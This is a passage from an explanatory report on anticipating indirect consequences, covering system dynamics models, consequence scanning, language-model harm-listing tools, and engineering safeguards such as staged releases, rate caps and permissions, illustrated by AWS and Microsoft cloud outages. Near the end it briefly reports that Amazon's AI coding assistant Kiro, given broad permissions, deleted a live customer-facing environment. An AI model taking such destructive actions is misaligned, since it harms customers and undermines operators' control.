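- More wrongful suspensions → (+) more appeals waiting → (+) longer waits to correct a record → (+) more wrongful suspensions, because an uncorrected record can stop the next payment too.
- More appeals waiting → (+, delay) more trained officers → (−) fewer appeals waiting.

The first loop is reinforcing and the second is balancing. The agency can't tell from the diagram which loop will be stronger or what effect the training delay will have. It needs a system dynamics model to work this out. The model gives numbers to the stocks (amounts that build up, such as waiting appeals) and to the flows that fill and empty them.

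Leave the reinforcing loop aside and suppose that 1,000 appeals arrive every month. The agency's 16 officers clear 50 each, or 800. At the end of each month, the agency hires one trainee for every full 200 appeals waiting. Working through the months gives these results:

| | Trainees start work at once | Training takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| Largest backlog | 450 | 1,600 |
| Month in which the backlog clears | 7 | 13 |
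| Officers the agency ends up with | 24 | 75 |

Twenty officers could handle the appeals, but with the delay, the agency hires far too many because it keeps reacting to the backlog and ignores the trainees it already has. A futures wheel would probably contain one entry for all this, "the agency hires more officers".

Researchers call it "policy resistance" when a policy fails or causes new problems because of such interactions. *The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* gives two cases. Wells in South East Asia, dug to protect people from diarrhoea caused by dirty surface water, exposed a huge population to arsenic. In the United Kingdom, making homes more airtight to save energy increased people's exposure to radon, a radioactive gas.

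A model would have helped in these cases only if somebody had included arsenic or radon. *Long drives and red tape*, a study of rural veterans' access to doctors, warns that a causal loop diagram records what its makers believe and does not prove that one thing causes another. The standard advice, which *Systems approaches in public health* repeats, is to model a problem and never a whole system. This keeps a model small enough to understand, but an agency that models only the problem of overpayments may decide that rents are irrelevant.

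Time for discussion seems to help people identify indirect links. In *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand*, researchers worked with experts to diagram why patients ask for treatments of little value. The direct links mostly came from the experts' first thoughts, while indirect links often emerged after they had deliberated.

### Consequence scanning and technology assessment

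Product teams rarely have time to build a simulation. The British think tank Doteveryone designed a workshop for them, described in *Consequence Scanning*, in which they answer three questions. What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature? Which positive ones do we want to focus on? Which do we want to mitigate? Teams ask these questions when they first conceive the product, when they plan the development schedule and when they create a feature. They record the answers and make somebody responsible for acting on them.

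A software tester's blog post, *Result!* (2022), describes a practice session in which participants played the team about to launch Facebook's Portal device. They sorted consequences into ones they could control, influence or only monitor. The benefits agency could do the same. It controls how much notice a claimant gets before a suspension, can influence how promptly employers file their records, and can only monitor rent arrears. The agency then has a next step for each consequence, even if nobody knows how likely that consequence is.

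The charity mySociety, which has used the method, notes in *What is consequence scanning?* that intended consequences aren't always positive; the agency may intend to close local offices, for example. mySociety also finds that the workshop works best with varied participants from both sides of a service, which here would mean including claimants. Salesforce, a large software company, reports in *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* that it uses the method too. That is evidence of the method's appeal, but not that it prevents harm. Robodebt's managers already had warnings and did not act on them, so a written record is useful only if someone with authority has to respond to it.

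Technology assessment covers similar questions on a larger scale, usually to advise a government on what to fund, permit or regulate. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Assessors typically describe a technology, consider how it may spread, study its effects on different groups and compare possible policies. They can commission surveys or economic studies to check a link that workshop participants could only guess at, but this takes much longer, and a software team may have changed its product by the time they finish. Some recent projects also involve the public. The Global AI Dialogues, a series of workshops, combined technology assessment with foresight methods to collect laypeople's views on generative AI in Nigeria, Germany and Japan.

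### Language models that list harms

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several research tools that use language models to suggest consequences. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could harm different people, and ExploreGen proposes uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act. Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents similar to the application a developer is building. Other researchers use models to collect harms from published accounts. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a language model extracted 36,793 negative impacts of AI from 12,385 news articles. Starting from reported events is an advantage, but such a collection may miss harms that are too slow or indirect to make the news.

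In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether help from a language model improves a group's work. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams drew futures wheels, some imagined the experience of a particular person affected, and some brainstormed freely. Half the teams could also ask a language model for hints, more ideas, groupings or real incidents. Five raters then judged every benefit, risk and countermeasure the teams proposed.

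For a chatbot companion, the teams with AI produced 48 percent more entries, and raters found their risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) but no more original. For a medical system that allocates kidneys, quality improved on only a few measures. The paper reports that AI increased the number of entries for this system by 22 percent, but its table lists 138 entries with AI and 98 without, a rise of 41 percent. The 22 percent figure matches the increase in benefits alone.

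Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people identified themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while those the model suggested mostly concerned what an AI system can or can't do. This observation may matter more for understanding second- and third-order consequences than their more formal findings. One participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the tool's suggestions.

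The study's design limits what we can conclude. The ten workshops tested three methods for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, each with and without AI. Only one team tried each combination, so the influence of one unusually knowledgeable member could look like an effect of the software. The model, GPT-4.1, is also well behind current ones. People who volunteer to test such tools may care more about harm than most developers do, a bias that *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) says earlier studies did not control for.

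Language models can also draw causal diagrams. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, and the best scored 92.9 percent for translating written descriptions into diagrams and following instructions. But a model can accurately translate a description that is false. Schoenberg and colleagues worry that the training data may not include how people who write little online, including children, older adults and indigenous societies, understand causes.

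### Plausible lists and real decisions

The usual standard in all this work is plausibility. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes a test that gives a model one point each for a correct first-order effect, a plausible second-order effect and a plausible third-order effect. Another language model scores the answers. A fluent answer can earn full marks even if the effects it predicts never occur.

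Bengston's account of the futures wheel has the same limitation. He gives examples of third-order consequences that he considers important and not obvious, such as less wildlife tourism as forest habitats change, but he doesn't compare the wheel's entries with later events. That comparison can be hard to make. A third-order effect on housing, for example, could take years to appear, and rents might have risen anyway. Comparing predictions with outcomes is much easier in software. *Software World Models* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a change to a program will affect, using records of what happened when such changes ran, but its main predictor covers only one step ahead.

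Glenn accepts that the wheel can blur the timing and probability of consequences. He and Bengston argue that a wheel provides possibilities for further thought, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

Whether this reply is good enough depends on what the group will do with the list. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H. It is worth taking if the probability of the harm is greater than

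C / H.

If the benefits agency can prevent $1 million of harm by spending $10,000 to track rent arrears, the tracking is worthwhile as long as the harm has more than a 1 percent chance of happening. A group that can't distinguish 20 percent from 50 percent can still make that decision. But if the only remedy is to delay the program at a cost of $400,000, the threshold is 40 percent, and a plausible story about the harm isn't enough for the agency to decide whether to delay.

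A committee that spends two hours on a wheel with 155 entries has about 46 seconds for each, so it has to choose which to discuss, and any sensible choice involves some judgement of likelihood. The committee can leave most entries without a probability. For the few that would change an expensive decision, it should write down a probability and a date so that somebody can later check whether it was right.

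## Testing and limiting automation in operation

A committee that uses a futures wheel may wait years to learn which of its predictions were right. Engineers can often find out much sooner by running a model of a system, or the system itself, and watching what happens. They can also limit how much an automated action changes before somebody notices a mistake, which helps even with consequences nobody predicted.

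### Searching a simplified design

A model checker works on a simplified design, which an engineer writes as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. Each combination of values is a state. The checker takes every step the design allows from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no more. The engineer also supplies a rule, such as "the script never deletes a file less than ten days old". If a state breaks the rule, the checker lists the steps that led to it.

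The script that deleted an accountant's newly saved billing record first lists the old files and later deletes them. The accountant saves once, so there are three possible orders. If she saves before the script makes its list, the script leaves the file alone because it is no longer old. If she saves after the deletion, the new file survives. If she saves between the two steps, the script deletes the new file, which breaks the rule. A checker always tries this last order, which a tester might never hit.

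In a larger design, three programs of ten steps each can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways. Many of these lead to the same state, so the checker doesn't have to follow each one. If only each program's position mattered, there would be 11³ = 1,331 states. But twenty yes-or-no variables could multiply that to nearly 1.4 billion, so engineers have to simplify, and the checker can't find a fault in anything they leave out. It also can't find a fault that enters the code later, as DynamoDB's race condition did.

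Model checking is also poorly suited to metastable failures. Isaacs and colleagues note that most work on model checking doesn't discuss them. One reason may be that, by their definition, a metastable system can always return from its failed states to its healthy ones but usually takes a very long time to do so. A checker that tests only whether recovery is possible would therefore pass such a system.

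### From a model to a real server

Engineers can use simulation to estimate how long recovery takes. Each run follows one random sequence of events, with assumed or measured delays, so engineers repeat the run to see what usually happens. The results depend on those delays and on which parts of the system the simulator includes.

Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS or had ties to it, combine several models with tests of the real service:

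| Tool | What it represents | Typical cost of an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | Average behaviour of queues and retries | Seconds |
| Simulator | Individual requests, queues and timers | Minutes |
| Emulator | Real servers and network, with a pause in place of the real work | Hours |
| Stress test | The service itself | Hours or more |

A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Here the state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. Because the chain takes little computing power to run, engineers can try thousands of settings with it, then test a few dozen in the simulator and even fewer in the emulator.

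The main example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. The client waits five seconds for an answer and retries up to five times. The queue holds 150 requests. In the chain, once about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting for a retry, the system will probably move towards a full queue and stay there.

The simulator's results matched the chain's predictions. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten simulated minutes, then returned it to five. The server had still not recovered when the run ended half an hour later. With a queue limit of 35, it recovered.

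A shorter queue probably helps because it reduces waiting time. If a server handles ten requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and the client has given up long before the server reaches it. In a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the server rejects more requests but answers the ones it accepts in time.

The emulator also reproduced the failure, but after the surge, retries made up a 20 percent higher share of requests than in the simulator, and the researchers had not yet found out why. The chain's numerical predictions can be much further off, and they get worse as retries multiply the work, which is when engineers most need them. It seems safer to use the chain to decide which settings to test than to predict how bad a failure would be.

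Isaacs and colleagues report no comparison with a stress test of a real service, although they say the earlier results have little practical value without one. They were already using the tools on some AWS services when the paper appeared in May 2025, but they don't name those services, so outsiders can't tell whether the lease manager that collapsed that October was among them.

### Causing faults on purpose

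In fault injection, engineers deliberately stop a server, delay messages or fill a disk, then watch how the system responds. Doing this to a live system is often called chaos engineering. An advantage of fault injection is that it doesn't require a complete list of connections. If the administrator deleted the old logs on a realistic copy of the server, the billing job would fail there, showing that it depended on them.

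That works only if the copy runs the billing job and the test lasts until the job starts. The administrator also has to watch more than the disk gauge.

The result of a fault test also depends on the size of the fault and the load at the time. A ten-second network fault brings down the example database at 280 queries a second, but at 140 the database recovers by itself. A team that injects faults only at night, when traffic is low and a mistake would affect the fewest people, could therefore pass the test every time. Testing at the busiest hour is more informative, but it may cause the outage the team wants to prevent.

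Engineers can also inject faulty data. In fuzz testing, a program generates large numbers of odd or invalid inputs, including combinations nobody would think to write. Microsoft planned such tests for Azure Front Door, its service for delivering web traffic, after two outages in October 2025.

### Releasing a change in stages

Staged release exposes a change to a few machines or users first, then to more, with health checks between stages. Because the new code handles real traffic, this can reveal faults that no test reproduced, but only if they appear while the change is still in an early stage.

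Suppose a new version crashes a server about once in every 10,000 hours of running. If the first stage of the release runs on 100 servers for ten hours, or 1,000 server-hours, there is a 90 percent chance that no server crashes. After the release reaches 10,000 servers, one of them crashes about every hour. A defect that appears only under an unusual load may go undetected for much longer. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft released the defect behind its November 2026 outage in stages over several weeks, and that its load tests had used different traffic and hardware.

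The software that releases updates in stages can itself fail. In September 2020 Microsoft prepared an update for Azure Active Directory, the service that checks who is signing in to Microsoft 365 and many other applications. Such updates normally passed through five groups of servers, or rings, over several days. The first ring held no customer data and the second served only Microsoft's staff. Microsoft used automated health checks to decide whether an update could move from one ring to the next.

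This update made the servers crash at startup, a fault the first ring would have exposed. But the release system sent it to all five rings at once because a latent defect kept the system from reading its instructions correctly, according to Microsoft (quoted in Tech Monitor, 2020). ZDNET reports that engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong. The automatic rollback failed because the same defect had corrupted the records it needed, so they had to reverse the update by hand.

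The outage lasted almost three hours. Microsoft's *RCA* (2020) puts the sign-in success rate at 81 percent in Europe, where it was late evening, and at 17 percent in the Americas. In Asia it fell from 72 percent to 32 percent as the working day began. Some administrators couldn't read Microsoft's updates about the problem, because they had to sign in to see them.

Staging and rollback relied on the same records, so one defect could disable both protections. If each failed once in 100 releases, the risk of both failing together may have been much closer to one in 100 than to the one in 10,000 expected from independent failures.

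Microsoft fixed the defect and began a larger repair of the release system, but before it had finished the repair, another sign-in outage occurred in March 2021. Microsoft said it had completed the first phase and that the second, due in the middle of the year, would prevent both types of outage. Its new backup sign-in system didn't help during the March outage. Microsoft's *Notification* explains that the backup could issue tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, but that checking them still depended on the part that had failed.

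### A faulty file that passed every check

Azure Front Door receives web traffic at more than 200 sites and passes it to Microsoft's and customers' applications. Customers expect changes to their settings to take effect worldwide within minutes, so the staged release of those changes had to be quick. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how the service failed twice in one month.

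On 9 October the protection system had correctly blocked some incompatible settings. Engineers then cleaned up the blocked records by hand, which bypassed the protection, and the settings crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft then tightened its procedures so that nobody could bypass the system again.

On 29 October nobody bypassed it. A different sequence of changes produced another set of incompatible settings, and each server loaded them and reported that it was healthy. The servers crashed later, when they cleared the old settings from memory. By then the release had passed every stage, and the faulty settings had replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies.

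CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, which relies on Microsoft's preliminary report, says a software defect let the settings bypass the safety checks. According to the later account, which is more useful, the checks ran as designed but finished too early. The outage lasted eight hours and 20 minutes. Alaska Airlines reported problems, and the Scottish Parliament suspended voting.

Servers now fully process new settings before they report success, and Microsoft expects to detect a bad change within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and longer waits, so a change that once took five to ten minutes to reach every site took about 45 by December 2025. As a side effect, a customer who needs to block an attack may wait longer for a new firewall rule to work everywhere, because these rules travel by the same route.

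Microsoft also planned a separate process on each server, called the Food Taster, that would try new settings first and handle no customer traffic. If the new settings crashed it, the processes that serve customers would keep using the old settings. This protects against faults that appear while the Food Taster is loading or processing the settings file. A fault that appears only with real traffic could still get past it.

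### Caps on the rate of change

A cap limits how much a system may change in a given time. Suppose faulty automation would otherwise remove half a fleet of servers within seconds. If it may remove only 5 percent of the original capacity every ten minutes, the loss takes about

(50 / 5) × 10 = 100 minutes.

If engineers need 50 minutes to find the cause, as they did with DynamoDB's missing addresses, about a quarter of the fleet will be gone by the time they can stop the removal. That is too much if each server was using 80 percent of its capacity, because the remaining ones would be full after 40 minutes, when a fifth of the fleet had gone. A sensible cap therefore depends on both spare capacity and the time people need to respond.

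The same cap also slows down correct removals. If a real fault breaks 30 percent of the servers, some of them stay in service for about an hour, and at first nearly a third of requests go to machines that can't answer.

AWS designed some of its load balancers to make a similar trade-off. If too few servers pass their health checks, the load balancer "fails open" and sends traffic to all the servers, including those that failed. This helps when the checks are wrong, as they were for a time in October 2025. But AWS warns that requests will fail if the servers really can't handle the traffic.

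AWS's Gateway Load Balancer kept existing connections attached to a failed server, so applications could lose service for several minutes. In September 2026, AWS introduced an option that signals both ends to drop the connection and start again, which it says can shorten the interruption to seconds (AWS, 2026).

Removing machines too readily can be worse. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an outage on 29 September 2026 that affected the company's AI services in central Sweden. An update cleared several caches at the busiest time of day, and requests to a supporting service rose to about 20 times normal. The service's machines ran out of network connections. Their health check required a database connection, so they failed it and restarted automatically, which left fewer machines to handle the load.

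Adding machines and computing power didn't help. Engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database, and service recovered 18 minutes later, nearly six hours after customers first had trouble. The database had been healthy all along. A cap on automatic restarts might have kept more machines running, although they would still have been short of connections.

### Retry limits, load shedding and circuit breakers

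A fixed number of retries is a weak limit because the total still rises with the number of failures. A retry budget limits the total. If the application in the earlier database example may send retries equal to only 5 percent of its 280 new queries a second, the load can't exceed

1.05 × 280 = 294.

The database can answer 300 queries a second, which leaves six a second to spare. After the ten-second network fault, it would clear its backlog of about 2,940 queries in just over eight minutes without anyone's help. But on an ordinary day, if a brief fault loses 10 percent of the queries, the application can retry only half of the lost ones.

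The queue limit of 35 in Isaacs and colleagues' example is a simple form of load shedding, but it can cause the server to reject requests unnecessarily. If 45 requests arrive together, the server refuses about ten, even though it could answer them all within the client's five seconds.

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service after too many of its requests have failed. It waits, lets a few trial requests through, and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. This gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. For example, if one of a database's ten equal parts breaks, a tenth of all requests fail, and a breaker set to trip at a 5 percent failure rate cuts users off from the nine parts that still work. A separate breaker for each part would avoid this, as long as the program knows which part each request needs.

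Limits that engineers chose for normal conditions may also be wrong for unusual ones. On 30 September 2026, the day after the Swedish outage, a surge of requests overwhelmed a service that manages Microsoft's network gateways. The service already had throttling and other protection against overload, but Microsoft found that these did not sufficiently protect the most important work. An earlier change had increased the time each request took. If each request takes twice as long, a limit on the number of requests lets in twice as much work.

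### Permissions, undo and a manual stop

Narrow permissions limit what an automated system can change, whatever its instructions. If the clean-up script can delete files only in the log folder, an empty variable can't make it erase the rest of the disk. It could still delete the billing job's files, because those are in the log folder.

Broad permissions also allowed Amazon's Kiro to delete a live environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that several employees confirmed a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer, and that one of them called the outages "entirely foreseeable". AWS now requires a second person's approval, which could stop a deletion like Kiro's but could also delay an urgent repair if nobody else is available. Changing permissions is also risky. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 began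 with a permissions change meant to make its database safer.

Designers can also make actions reversible. Instead of deleting old logs, the script could move them to a holding folder for 30 days, so the administrator could restore the billing files in minutes. But moving files within the same disk frees no space, so the holding folder would have to be on a second disk.

DynamoDB's DNS system made changes very easy to reverse. In Kazuya's transcript, Craig Howard explains that an Enactor builds each plan as a separate tree of records, then redirects customers to it by changing one pointer at the top. Engineers can return to the old plan by changing the pointer back, but only if that plan still exists. In October 2025, the clean-up had deleted it.

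A backup copy of a system's settings can help it recover when it can't fetch them from the usual source. During the gateway outage of 30 September 2026, some customers lost their private connections to Microsoft's cloud because restarted gateways couldn't fetch their settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways automatically loaded the last good settings from their own storage, and the connections returned. Other parts of the outage lasted more than three hours longer.

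The simplest limit is a manual stop. It works best when the system can safely stay as it is, as with the DNS addresses that AWS froze for several days. Other stops have larger effects. Two weeks before the sign-in outage of 2020, a cooling failure at a Microsoft data centre in Britain led automated systems to shut down all computing, storage and network equipment. The shutdown protected customers' data but interrupted their service.

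Pausing an automated process can also cause problems when the pause ends. Microsoft had temporarily stopped operating system updates for a group of its gateways. When the restriction expired on 30 September, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways produced the surge described above. The updates were supposed to proceed gradually, but the pause had removed the gaps between them. For example, if 2,000 gateways normally update at a rate of 100 a day, a 20-day pause with no new schedule leaves all 2,000 due at once.

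Some gateways then lost both their main and spare machines. The first reported itself healthy before it had recovered its settings, so the update moved on to the second. Microsoft promised to make paused updates resume in stages by October 2026 and to improve the health checks by March 2027. It expected to improve load shedding by June 2027.

### What Amazon promised after October 2025

The list of changes in AWS's summary of its October 2025 outage includes several of these safeguards:

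| Promised change | Type of safeguard | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide | Manual stop | Done before AWS published the summary |
| Fix the race and add protection against wrong plans | Repair | Corrected version running everywhere by 28 October 2025, by AWS's account |
| Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover | Cap | Not established |
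| Add tests of the lease manager's recovery to the existing tests of scale | Recovery test | Not established |
| Slow incoming work in EC2's data propagation systems when the queue grows | Load shedding | Not established |

AWS gave no dates for the last three, which makes them hard to check. They may well be in use, since a company has little reason to announce a new internal test. In 2026 AWS added an option to its Gateway Load Balancer, but it concerns connections to failed servers and does not limit how much capacity a failover can remove, so it doesn't show whether the three are in use.

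Microsoft's list for Azure Front Door is easier to follow because most of the repairs have a status or a target month. By 19 December 2025, Microsoft had marked the software fixes, the extra release stages and the faster restart as complete. It planned to add the Food Taster in January 2026, reduce recovery time to under ten minutes in March, and strengthen the separation between customers in June. Microsoft reported this status itself, and outsiders can't inspect the software.

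### What operators have measured

None of these companies has published measurements of how these practices affect the frequency of outages. Isaacs and colleagues, who work at a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company), say that mechanisms such as retries, health checks and load shedding prevent or reduce the vast majority of failures in public clouds. They are in a good position to know, but they give no figures, so the claim rests on their word, and it is unclear what they counted as a failure.

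In October 2025, a Front Door server needed about 4.5 hours to reload its settings after a crash. Tiwari and colleagues report that keeping a copy of the settings on the server has cut this to about one hour. Faster reloading could shorten a similar outage considerably, but only if staff find the fault quickly and have good settings to reload.

The number of large outages is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. If a company averages two a year and they occur independently, it will have at most one in about 41 percent of years by chance, so a single quiet year after adding a safeguard is very weak evidence that it works.

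Companies could learn more by counting the faulty changes that each release stage stops and misses. The settings that Front Door's protection system blocked before 9 October would count as a success, even though engineers later bypassed the system. A company could also choose some routine changes at random, hold them longer in the first stage, and compare how many faults reach the last stage from these changes and from those held for the usual time.
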